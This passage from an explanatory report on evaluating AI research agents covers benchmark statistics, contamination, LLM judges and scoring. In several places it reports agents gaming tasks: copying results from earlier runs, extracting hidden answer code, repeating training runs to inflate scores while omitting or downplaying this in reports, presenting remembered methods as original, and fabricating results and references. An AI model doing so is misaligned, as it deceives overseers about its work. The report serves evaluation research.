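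Scores also vary with the scaffold. On PaperBench, changing the scaffold reversed the order of o1 and Claude. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares the effect of changing an agent's configuration with the effect of running it again. Differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. Someone who ran each configuration once could easily mistake a lucky run for a better design.

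Benchmark builders can draw papers at random and repeat runs, but they have no population of scaffolds to sample from and usually test one or two. An error bar on a score therefore applies only to the model with the scaffold used.

### What PaperBench's error bars cover

Starace and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, here from 19.4% to 22.6%. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

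The published standard error of 0.8 estimates only how much the score would vary if the same agent tried the same 20 papers again. Claude tried each paper three times, and its averages over the 20 papers were 18.2%, 21.7% and 19.6%. (The mean of these is 19.8%, slightly below the headline score.) The standard error is calculated from the spread of these three averages and treats the set of papers as fixed.

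An estimate of how Claude would do on other papers of this kind must also allow for variation between papers. Claude averaged 5% on one paper and 41% on another. The standard error across the 20 per-paper averages is about 2.0 points, which gives an interval of roughly 16% to 24%, more than twice as wide as the one based on the published figure.

More runs on the same papers would hardly reduce the standard error of Claude's average score. The standard deviation of its scores was about 8 points between papers and 7 points between runs on the same paper. With unlimited runs on the same 20 papers, the standard error would fall only from 2.0 to 1.8 points. If PaperBench had spread its 60 attempts over 60 papers, it would have been about 1.3. But each new paper needs a new rubric, which takes weeks to write, whereas another run needs only computing time.

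### Thousands of requirements from 20 papers

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark would ideally include more than 20 papers, but argue that the number of papers can be misleading. Each paper's rubric has hundreds of requirements, so the benchmark tests agents on thousands in total.

Pollsters know this problem well. If they interview 400 people in each of 20 villages, they have 8,000 answers, but neighbours tend to think alike, so the answers carry less information than 8,000 from across the country. Requirements from one paper resemble one another in the same way. An agent that misunderstands the method will fail many of them together. The standard formula for the number of independent observations that would carry the same information is:

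effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of requirements and m is the number per paper. The Greek letter ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within one paper are. It is 0 if two requirements from the same paper are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if an agent always passes or fails a whole paper. (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same measure to repeated attempts at one question.)

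PaperBench has 8,316 requirements, or about 416 per paper. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 between results on requirements from the same paper, the effective sample size is 8,316 / (1 + 415 × 0.1), or about 196.

| Correlation within a paper | Effective number of requirements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,316 |
| 0.05 | about 380 |
| 0.1 | about 196 |
| 0.3 | about 66 |
| 1 | 20 |

More detailed rubrics would add almost nothing. At a correlation of 0.1, 20 papers can yield at most 20 / 0.1 = 200 effective requirements, however many entries each rubric has. Doubling that limit would take 40 papers.

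The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and it may be a little pessimistic. If each of Claude's scores is treated as a simple share of requirements met, its results varied between papers about as much as a correlation of 0.05 would produce. Even so, treating all 8,316 requirements as independent would give a standard error of about 0.4 points, a fifth of the real one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within papers. These can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating them.

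The formula also assumes rubrics of equal size, but PaperBench's range from 69 requirements to 1,963. Five of the 20 papers supply 65% of all requirements. In the largest rubric, for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, 1,815 of the 1,963 requirements concern only whether some experiment ran. Each paper counts equally in the final average, so the long rubrics do not dominate the score, but they make the total number of requirements a misleading sign of variety.

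Still, the requirements that Starace and colleagues grade make the average partial score much more precise. If they had recorded only a pass or fail for each of 20 papers, a 20% pass rate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 2 for their detailed scores. But the requirements don't widen the range of research the benchmark covers or improve the estimate of how often an agent replicates a whole paper.

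The same issue arises whenever builders take several tasks from one paper. Kon and colleagues' 461 tasks come from only 51 papers, so if results on tasks from the same paper have a correlation of 0.1, the full set provides about as much information as 256 independent tasks.

### Intervals for pass rates

Pass rates from a few dozen tasks are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks in FrontierCS 2, or 58%. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 71%, so the result does not show whether this agent would beat the published code on most tasks of this kind. Mang and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, so the effect of the choice of tasks cannot be separated from random variation between runs, and the interval reflects both. The interval is probably slightly too narrow, because three of the tasks share one source and two share another.

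Intervals for single fields are even wider. FrontierCS 2 has nine machine-learning tasks. If an agent passed five of them, the 95% interval for its pass rate would run from about 27% to 81%, so it might usually fail such tasks or usually pass them.

ResearchGym's agent won one of 15 runs, with three runs on each of five tasks. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 0.2% to 32%, but runs on the same task are not independent. If all runs on a task ended the same way, the sample would effectively be five tasks, and one success in five gives an interval of about 0.5% to 72%. The agent won only one of its three runs on the successful task, so the runs were not that alike, and a fair interval would lie somewhere between the two. True success rates of 2% and 25% are both compatible with the result.

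### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Small benchmarks are better at comparing agents than at measuring one agent's ability. When two agents try the same papers, some papers are hard for both. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each paper, which is called a paired comparison, removes much of the effect of this shared difficulty.

With the first PaperBench scaffold, Claude scored an average of 6.6 points higher than o1 across 20 papers and was ahead on 15 of them. Because both models tried the same papers, their scores can be compared paper by paper, which gives the gap a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval of 2.5 to 11 points. If they had tried different sets of 20 papers, the standard error would be about 2.6 points and the interval about 1 to 12 points.

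For pass rates, only the tasks on which the agents differ help to rank them. Suppose agent A passes 28 of 48 tasks and agent B passes 22. The totals are compatible with very different evidence:

| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 22 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Second case | 14 | 14 | 8 | 12 |

In the first case, A won all six tasks on which the agents differed. Two equally good agents would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time, so A is probably better. In the second case, A won 14 and B won 8, and two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. Someone who sees only the two pass rates cannot tell these cases apart, which is a good reason for builders to publish results task by task.

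Miller recommends reporting the differences between models with their paired standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that also averaging repeated answers can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. Agent benchmarks benefit less because a run can take hours and cost hundreds of dollars. Mang and colleagues placed their 12 agents on a single capability scale and calculated 90% intervals by resampling the tasks. The intervals overlapped unless the agents were far apart on the scale.

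Comparing models on the same papers does not correct for an unrepresentative selection of papers. If Claude is better than o1 at small experiments with a numerical target, a paired comparison will provide stronger evidence of that, but o1 could still be better at theory or large training runs.

### The case for a few deep tasks

Builders have good reasons for keeping benchmarks small. Several earlier benchmarks have only two to seven long tasks, and Garikaparthi and colleagues also chose depth over breadth. They found that deleting a single function rarely removes a paper's method from its code, because parts of the method are scattered through shared utilities, settings files and names. Two authors therefore compared their versions of each task and resolved the doubtful cases by hand. Language-model agents did this work poorly when the team tried them.

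Even careful preparation involves compromises. For the category-learning task, the team kept the code for LoRA, a general technique that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, because the baselines use it. They recognised that this might steer agents towards similar ideas. Every method the agents proposed for this task used LoRA, so the starting code may partly explain the methods' lack of variety. In a benchmark of five tasks, a choice like this affects a fifth of the results. A larger team preparing hundreds of tasks in haste would probably make many such choices without noticing.

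Long tasks are also expensive to run. Starace and colleagues estimated in 2025 that one attempt at a paper with o1 cost about $400, plus $66 for grading. At those prices, testing an agent once on each paper would cost about $9,300 for 20 papers and $186,000 for 400.

A small benchmark also lets its builders read what the agents did and find problems that a pass rate from a thousand tasks would not reveal. Garikaparthi and colleagues studied more than 35 runs, containing over a billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and found that agents waited for hours on crashed programs and proposed the same idea under different names.

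The number of tasks needed depends on the conclusion. One genuine win on a benchmark of any size shows that an agent can beat a published method at least once. Estimating how often it does so takes many more tasks. For a pass rate near 50%, a margin of error of 10 points requires about 96 independent tasks, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384. Mang and colleagues are holding back more than 100 further tasks, and a result on all of their roughly 150 tasks would have a margin of about 8 points.

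## Contamination and the need for recent papers

Treating a benchmark score as a measure of research ability assumes that the model did not already have the answers. This is hard to guarantee with published papers, because developers train language models on text and code from the public web, where authors want their papers to spread.

### How an answer reaches a model

What counts as the answer depends on the task. In a withheld-method task, it is the published method, which the paper explains in full. In a prediction task, it is the paper's results. In a replication task, the agent already has the paper, so the answer is the authors' code or any other working implementation.

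A model can learn the answer in training from the paper itself, from the authors' code, or from later papers, surveys, blog posts and software libraries that describe the method. This happens to widely used benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave training leakage and flawed tests as the reasons for dropping a popular set of software problems. It discusses contamination in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

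An agent can also find the answer during the run. If it has web access, it may find the paper or the code, and the answer may also be in the files it works with. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun the code of published papers. They found that 20 of its 45 hardest tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading a result from a file already in the repository.

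Agents can also find answers while working on a task, for instance in files left by earlier runs. In an early trial of ResearchGym, Claude Code could not generate some data it needed, so it searched the disk, found folders from five previous runs and copied their precomputed results. Garikaparthi and colleagues isolated the runs before collecting their final results. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that gave a task's expected answer.

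Benchmark builders can also contaminate their own benchmarks by what they publish. Garikaparthi and colleagues released the full records of their agents' runs so that others could study them. Later models may have been trained on dozens of attempts at the same five tasks, including some by agents that had received a hint about the published method.

### When a model knows only the follow-up work

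It is not always obvious whether a model had the answer. One ResearchGym task is to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The published method, SD-LoRA, trains small add-ons to a model and treats the size of each update separately from its direction. Suppose a model never saw that paper but saw a later one whose review of earlier work mentions that separating size from direction helps, and the agent then proposes doing so.

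If the model learned from a later paper which idea works, that is contamination. A single sentence identifying the idea reveals about as much as the hint in Garikaparthi and colleagues' experiment. The agent would still deserve credit for making the idea work, but not for coming up with it.

If the model knows only LoRA, the general technique on which SD-LoRA builds, it has ordinary background knowledge. LoRA dates from 2021, and the authors of SD-LoRA knew it too. A workable dividing line is what the authors could have read before their own paper came out. Earlier material is background, even if it contains most of the ingredients. Later material is contamination if it reveals the method or that the method works, whether or not it cites the source paper. (Another team may have had the same idea independently.)

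Some knowledge from after a paper's publication gives an agent an advantage without revealing anything about the paper's method. Examples include a faster software library or a better general recipe for training. The agent then has better tools than the authors had, so matching their result is a little less impressive.

### The date rule

A simple rule avoids most of these judgements: a task is clean for a model only if the source paper first became public after the model's training cutoff. The rule also rules out contamination from follow-up work, since that appears later than the paper. Any claim that a benchmark is clean must therefore specify the model.

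The risk of contamination depends on when a paper first became public, which is often months before the conference. Many authors post a preprint when they submit. ICLR also reviews papers publicly, so its submissions are online about half a year before the conference. ResearchGym's papers all come from 2025 conferences, but three of the five were public in 2024.

| ResearchGym task | Conference | First public |
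|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories | ICLR, April 2025 | October 2024 |
| Matching images to text | ICLR, April 2025 | October 2024 |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | ICLR, April 2025 | October 2024 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | ICML, July 2025 | By June 2025 |
| Splitting materials-science text | ACL, July 2025 | By June 2025 |

OpenAI gives GPT-5, the main model in these tests, a cutoff of 30 September 2024. All five tasks are therefore uncontaminated for it, although the three ICLR papers appeared at most a few weeks after that date. The agent's one win in 15 runs came on the time-series task, whose paper appeared about eight months after the cutoff, so memory of the paper cannot explain the win. The agent's method also differed from the published one.

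The two commercial scaffolds used newer models. OpenAI puts GPT-5.2's cutoff at the end of August 2025, by which time all five papers were public. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5's knowledge is reliable up to May 2025 and its training data runs to August. The ICLR papers predate both dates and the other two fall between them, so contamination can't be ruled out for any of the five tasks with either model.

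Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers published "likely after" the training cutoffs of widely used models. The papers did come out after GPT-5's cutoff, but not after the cutoffs of the models they added later. If those later models had memorized the papers, it helped them little. Codex averaged 62% of the published scores and Claude Code 24%, counting tasks without a valid result as zero.

PaperBench's papers, from ICML 2024, vary more in age. This is how four of the twenty compare with the cutoffs of the two leading models in the original tests:

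| PaperBench paper | First public | o1 (cutoff October 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cutoff April 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequential Neural Score Estimation* | October 2022 | Could have seen it | Could have seen it |
| *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* | June 2023 | Could have seen it | Could have seen it |
| *Challenges in Training PINNs* | February 2024 | Too late | Could have seen it |
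| *SAPG* | July 2024 | Too late | Too late |

Two other OpenAI models in those tests, GPT-4o and o3-mini, have the same cutoff as o1, while the cutoff for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is in mid-2024. Some models could therefore have trained on more of the papers than others, and Claude could have trained on more than o1. This probably did not decide how those two ranked, because changing the scaffold reversed their order, and a scaffold does not affect what a model learned in training.

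The risk is larger for the newer scores, because all twenty papers were public by the end of July 2024, before the training cutoff of GPT-5 and its successors. Nobody knows how much of the rise from 21% to 40% comes from contamination. PaperBench gives agents the paper, so having memorized its text adds little, but having memorized the authors' code could help a lot.

For prediction tasks, only the comparison between the two ideas has to be new. In Wen and colleagues' test pairs, at least one idea is newer than the training cutoff, so any paper comparing the two must also be newer than the cutoff, even if the other idea is years old.

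Training cutoffs are approximate. Companies often train a model further after its main training on web text, and the published cutoff may not cover all the data they use. A paper that appeared a few days after the cutoff therefore offers much weaker protection against contamination than one that appeared six months after it.

### Blocked websites

The date rule does not help if the agent can look up the paper. Starace and colleagues listed blocked sites for each PaperBench paper, including those with the authors' own code or other people's replications. After the runs, a program searched the agents' logs for these addresses, and people reviewed the matches. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs (1.5%) and set those scores to zero.

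At that rate, violations could hardly have changed the averages even if they had gone unnoticed. But the program could find only the addresses on its list and would have missed an agent that used an unlisted copy of the code, so 1.5% is a minimum.

ResearchGym blocks forbidden pages in advance instead of checking for them later. It blocks 160 addresses for five papers, an average of 32 each, including mirror sites, project pages and mentions on the code-hosting site GitHub. The number of pages to block grows as people discuss a paper. ResearchGym's limit on search dates helps with pages the team missed. FrontierCS 2 avoids the problem by cutting off internet access.

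### InnovationEval: rediscovering a method from January 2026

The most direct evidence of how much agents benefit from remembering a paper comes from a test based on a single source paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, which the research organisation Epoch AI built to test whether agents can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper.

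In January 2026, the paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique, which developers apply after a model's general training on text. The model receives feedback on a failed attempt, then learns to answer without the feedback as it would have answered with it.

Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and decide when to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

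Only Sol improved on the baseline, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%.

To illustrate the two percentages, suppose the baseline scores 50 and SDPO scores 60. Sol's method would score 53.5 with no time limit, but 51.5 in the time SDPO takes. The second score matters when computing time is scarce, as it usually is in post-training.

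#### Misleading reports

Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. If a method is no better than the baseline and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the baseline on average.

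The agents' transcripts show that both recognised repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model during training). Its final report mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's report left them out. After Owen and Bye discounted the repeats, Fable 5 had no improvement. Owen and Bye think the repeated runs were probably reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score instead of the intended goal, but they cannot tell how much was deliberate rather than confused.

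The reports also overstated how new the methods were. They described at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the agents had drawn on, as their reasoning shows. Someone therefore had to check every result by hand, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

#### Models that knew the method

While Owen and Bye were finishing the project, new models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They tested these models too, and in a separate run they gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

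| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apparently remembered the paper | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Apparently remembered the paper | Below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5 | Had the paper's text | Below SDPO |

GPT-6 Astra built its method from a partial version of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO or said that its method came from earlier work, but it searched the starting code for "SDPO" while programming. Owen and Bye conclude that Astra's score came mostly from memory. Someone who saw only the scores and Astra's report might have thought Astra was the most inventive agent. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed. The change it presented as its main contribution accounted for little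 of its score.

Knowing the method was therefore not enough. Owen and Bye infer that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks, and the hint experiment in ResearchGym suggested the same with older models. When a model has the answer and still fails, contamination cannot explain the failure, so these runs are good evidence of weak execution.

Contamination still matters. Astra came first, and a remembered idea should become more valuable to agents as they get better at execution, because an agent that can build whatever it thinks of needs only the idea.

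A test on one paper cannot support much more than this. SDPO may be unusually hard to discover or implement, and nobody has given human researchers the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours. Most researchers who try to improve post-training presumably find nothing as good as SDPO, so the test compares models with a success selected from many attempts. Astra also differs from Sol in more than its memory, so it is impossible to tell how many of its extra points came from the paper. Only Fable 5 was tested both with and without the paper. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test on more papers, and note that recent models already score far better than models would have a year earlier.

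The test also shows that a paper doesn't stay new to models for long. SDPO became public in January 2026, and by early October two leading models seemed to have learned about it in training.

### How CORE-Bench aged

CORE-Bench's maintainers studied what happened as agents approached the maximum score. In its hardest version, an agent receives a paper's code, data and basic instructions and must get the code running to answer questions about the results. The 45 tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

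Scores rose quickly in 2025. On the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.44%, or two of 45 tasks. Late that year, the maintainers published results for Claude Opus 4.5. The following week, as they describe in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the same model did far better with Claude Code than with their scaffold. They spent three days checking these results, corrected a few grading errors and declared the benchmark solved.

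Nadgir and colleagues then used language models to search the logs for suspicious behaviour and read the flagged cases themselves. Besides the 20 tasks with shortcuts, they found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers, badly worded questions and unsolvable tasks. These problems had been in the benchmark from the start but became visible only when scores were high, because weaker agents had not got far enough to run into them.

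The team repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a corrected set of 39. Scores stayed high on this set, with Claude Opus 4.6 solving all 39 tasks and several other agents missing only one. The team also tested agents on 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science, and two agents solved all of them. The high scores therefore came mainly from agents' ability to rerun other people's code, not from shortcuts.

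These checks do not rule out memorization, however. The team selected the 19 tasks mostly from a pool written at the same time as the original benchmark, so their source papers are at least as old, and the models may have been trained on them. The new tasks test whether the skill carries over to other fields, not whether it carries over to papers outside the models' training data.

A benchmark can still reveal differences between agents when top scores are near the maximum. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them with the scaffold that gave GPT-5.4 its lowest score. Agents also judged their own success poorly. Five OpenAI models passed 93% of their runs on average but put their confidence at 32%.

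Nadgir and colleagues then tested whether agents help people reproduce papers. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences, people working with an agent took less than half as long as people working alone. The real saving may be larger, because a fifth of those working alone had not finished by the three-hour limit. A benchmark that can no longer rank the best models may therefore still help show what they are useful for.

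### What each remedy costs

Benchmark builders have several ways to limit contamination, and all of them give something up.

| Remedy | What it does not stop | Cost | Comparing scores over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers every year | Web searches, and models trained after the refresh | High | Possible if old models take the new test |
| Private tasks | Memory of a public source paper | Moderate | Easy while the tasks stay secret |
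| Blocked network | Anything learned in training | Low | Easy |
| Memory probes | Memories that the probe misses | Low | Easy, since the tasks do not change |
| Unpublished papers | Leaks from people involved | High | Hard, since each paper soon becomes public |

#### New papers every year

Refreshing the tasks addresses the cause most directly, but in benchmarks such as PaperBench, each new paper needs weeks of work on a rubric. Even a yearly schedule may be too slow, since models seemed to have memorized SDPO within nine months.

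New papers also make scores hard to compare across years. Suppose model A scored 30% on the 2025 tasks and model B, released a year later, scores 45% on the 2026 tasks. The 15-point difference means little because the new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones. A fair comparison requires testing A on the new tasks too, which are uncontaminated for an older model as long as it cannot search the web. If A scores 20% on them, B is 25 points better on the same unfamiliar papers. However, this means paying to run A again, and companies eventually withdraw their old models.

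The older model, A, can also help detect contamination if its cutoff is earlier than all the papers. If B scores 60% on the 2025 tasks and 45% on the 2026 tasks, it may remember the older papers, or those papers may be easier. If A scores 30% on both sets, they are probably about equally hard, and B's gap is more likely due to memory. If A's score drops by a similar amount, difficulty is the better explanation. With twenty papers in each set, only a large gap could be distinguished from chance.

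#### Private tasks

Starace and colleagues keep a held-out set of papers for internal use, and Mang and colleagues have held back part of FrontierCS 2. This keeps the rubrics, the grading code and the records of earlier attempts secret, but anyone can still read the source papers, so a private task made from an old public paper can be as contaminated as a public one. Outsiders also have to trust scores they cannot check.

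*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart. In slides presented in June, the EvalEval Coalition (2026) reports that public and private benchmarks saturate at similar rates. This is a good reason not to expect a private benchmark to last, but it does not show that secrecy fails to keep answers out of training data. Models also reach the top of a private benchmark when they become good at the task, as they did on CORE-Bench, and secrecy is not meant to prevent that.

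#### Blocked networks and memory probes

Blocking the network is easy and works for every model. Its main drawback is that it makes the task less realistic. Researchers read other people's papers while they work, and an agent that cannot do so may fail because it lacks a fact that any researcher would have looked up. A filtered search, as in ResearchGym, is more realistic, but someone has to update the filter as new copies of the answer appear.

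In a memory probe, evaluators ask the model about the source paper outside the task. They might give it the title and ask how the method works, or give it the results table with a few numbers missing. If the model fills in details it could not have guessed, they can mark that task as contaminated for that model. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the task is uncontaminated, because a model may fail to recall something on request but recognise it while working on the code. Evaluators can catch some of these cases by reading the logs, as happened when Astra searched for a name that nobody had given it.

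Probes let readers separate the tasks a model seems to remember from the rest, but they do not correct the score. They require few enough resources to run on every model, and evaluators should run them in a separate session so that the questions do not give the agent a hint.

#### Unpublished papers and unsolved problems

Papers that are not yet public give the strongest protection against contamination. A Princeton team used two NeurIPS submissions and asked their authors to judge the agents' work, a method that Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) calls "shadow evaluation". Authors must be willing to share a paper early and spend time on a rival version of it. The protection also ends when they publish, so later models cannot be tested under the same conditions.

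A benchmark can also make the known answer insufficient. MLS-Bench does this by giving the agent the best method its builders could reproduce. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* goes further and recommends problems that people have tried and failed to solve, provided that a program can check a solution. It also recommends optimisation problems, where the best human result can serve as a reference point without being the maximum score.

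Unsolved problems avoid contamination because a model cannot have memorised a solution that does not exist. But when an agent fails at one, nobody knows whether it could have succeeded, whereas a published paper proves that at least one method works. This protection also ends once somebody publishes a solution or beats the record. Models trained afterwards may have memorised the method, so evaluators again have to compare training dates with publication dates.

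## What counts as success: rubrics, judges and metrics

A benchmark score can misrepresent an agent's research ability even if the model has never seen the answer, because the agent's work may be graded incorrectly. Some benchmarks use an LLM judge. Others calculate a number from the agent's results, such as accuracy on a test set, and convert it to a common scale so that they can average different tasks. Agents can raise either kind of score without doing better research.

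### How an LLM judge grades one requirement

PaperBench needs a model to judge submissions because human experts took tens of hours to grade a single attempt at a paper. Starace and colleagues built a judge that decides separately whether a submission meets each requirement. For each decision, the judge receives the paper, the whole rubric, the requirement and the agent's submission. Submissions are often too long for the model to read at once, so it first ranks the files by relevance and keeps the top ten.

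The judge grades whether a result matches the paper's without access to the source code. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens.

To find out how often the judge is right, the team built a separate test called JudgeEval. People graded partial replications of five papers by hand, and the team compared the judge's verdicts with theirs. The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that deserved to pass, and recall is the share of the requirements truly met that the judge passed:

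F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a submission meets 40 of 100 requirements, and the judge passes 40, 33 of them correctly. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 33/40, or about 0.83. A judge that passed all 100 would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.40, for an F1 of 0.57.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
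| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because o1 was barely better and cost more than twelve times as much. Starace and colleagues call o3-mini a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert.

### What judging errors do to a score

The o3-mini judge disagreed with the human graders on about 17 of every 100 requirements. In the example above, the score of 40% is still correct because the judge's seven wrong passes cancel out its seven wrong failures. But errors cancel out completely only when there are as many wrong passes as wrong failures. The next table shows what happens to the score when 17 of 100 equally weighted verdicts are wrong.

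| True score | Every verdict equally likely to be wrong | Every error favours the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 70% | 97% |

Random errors by the judge pull scores towards 50%. If an agent meets 20 of 100 requirements, the judge has 80 chances to pass one by mistake and only 20 to fail one by mistake. These errors also shrink a true gap of 10 points between agents to about 7. Grading more requirements reduces the effect of luck but does not remove this distortion.

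Judging errors that favour one agent are worse than random errors because they can change the ranking. An agent with a true score of 20% would tie with one at 30% if errors raised its score by 10 points while the other agent's errors cancelled out. This could happen if one model writes more persuasive documentation, since the judge sees the documentation whatever it is grading. Starace and colleagues hope others will test judges with submissions designed to fool them.

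PaperBench's results suggest that the judge is not this lenient with weak work. If it passed 17% of unmet requirements, an agent that met none would score about 17%. But o3-mini averaged 2.6% when tested as an agent, so the judge must rarely have passed requirements that its submissions didn't meet. Some requirements failed automatically, because a submission without a run script gets no credit for execution or results. The judge is more likely to make mistakes on submissions with plausible code and subtle faults, which stronger agents probably produce more often.

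Later checks on harder judgements have been less reassuring. The judge that scored Faraday's replicated figures agreed only weakly with human researchers, although the researchers did not agree much with one another either. Grading a whole piece of research is harder than checking one requirement, and new work has no rubric written with the paper's author.

### Reviewing the paper or the work behind it

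*MLR-Bench* (2025) gave agents 201 open-ended machine-learning tasks and recruited ten experienced conference reviewers to check its LLM judge. The agents often invented experimental results, which a reviewer who reads only the manuscript is unlikely to notice.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial agents 13 topics in computer science and let each agent choose an idea, run experiments and write a paper. Each agent made three attempts per topic, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 each.

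An automated reviewer from Stanford, which is given only the manuscript, scored the papers on ICLR's 0 to 10 scale. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, compared with 5.59 for 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 for 100 that it had rejected, so Claude Code's papers looked about as good as a typical human submission.

The automated reviewer's scores barely separated the accepted papers from the rejected ones, however. Its average scores for the two groups differed by 0.25 points, while the human reviewers' averages differed by 1.52. Given how widely its scores varied, it would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair, because ICLR based its decisions partly on those same human scores, so a second set of human reviewers would also have shown a gap smaller than 1.52 points.

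Zhang, Wang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper with read-only access to the code and logs. The agents also looked up the references online. Finally, two of the human authors examined each paper and its files.

| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match their code or results | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
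| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared. Some of the mismatches were serious, such as results for baselines the agent had never run. Others were milder, since a reference to a real paper counted as false if it gave incorrect publication details.

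The second group of reviewers used other models and instructions, so scores may have dropped because these reviewers were stricter, not because they saw the code. But stricter reviewing would not explain why the pattern across topics reversed. Kimi Code's papers on topics that need a graphics processor scored 0.20 points higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the manuscript, and 0.50 points lower when reviewers saw the code. Experiments on those topics are harder to run correctly, but it is easier to make the papers look familiar and polished.

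Codex rarely misreported anything, but 41% of its papers rested on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single run of a method that varies from run to run. Both kinds of automated review gave credit for admitting negative results, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength. In their own judgement, none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference, but they did not audit the human papers in the same way. Starace and colleagues found similar faults in published work, where authors' code was often incomplete or had bugs.

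### Ideas that look innovative

A judge can also rate how new an idea is. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) compared such ratings with measured performance on seven tasks from competitions at machine-learning conferences, including removing the influence of certain training data from a model and predicting rainfall from satellite images. The team measured each agent's method against a baseline and the winning human entry, and separately had a language model rate how innovative the method was. The ratings corresponded poorly to performance.

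The finding means that a benchmark cannot use a judge's rating of innovation as a substitute for running the method. If it did, an agent could score well with proposals that sound original but don't work. The ratings may still have been right, because an idea's novelty does not determine how well it works. An agent may also spoil a good idea by implementing it badly. When the team gave a GPT-4o agent ideas from the best human entries and published papers, its average score fell slightly.

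### How the scale changes the result

Scoring by measured results avoids the judge's errors, but benchmark builders cannot directly average accuracy on one task with prediction error on another, so they convert each result to a common scale. The choice of scale can change the conclusions.

Suppose the baseline has an accuracy of 80%, the paper's method reaches 84% and the agent reaches 81%. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's result by the published one, which gives 81/84, or 0.96. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues instead measure how much of the gap between the baseline and the best human method the agent has closed:

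share of gap closed = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline) = (81 − 80) / (84 − 80) = 0.25

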